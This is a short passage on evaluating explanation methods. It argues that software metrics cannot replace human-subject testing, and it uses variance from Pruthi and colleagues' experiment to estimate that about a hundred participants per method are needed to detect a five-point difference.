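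Software can't show whether people will understand a display, how hard they will try, or whether they will set aside their own answer when an explanation contradicts it. Researchers who want to know which method helps people most still have to test people, preferably on the same items as the software. The p-values in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment imply that workers' match rates typically varied by about 13 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need roughly a hundred people per method, instead of ten, to reliably detect a five-point difference.
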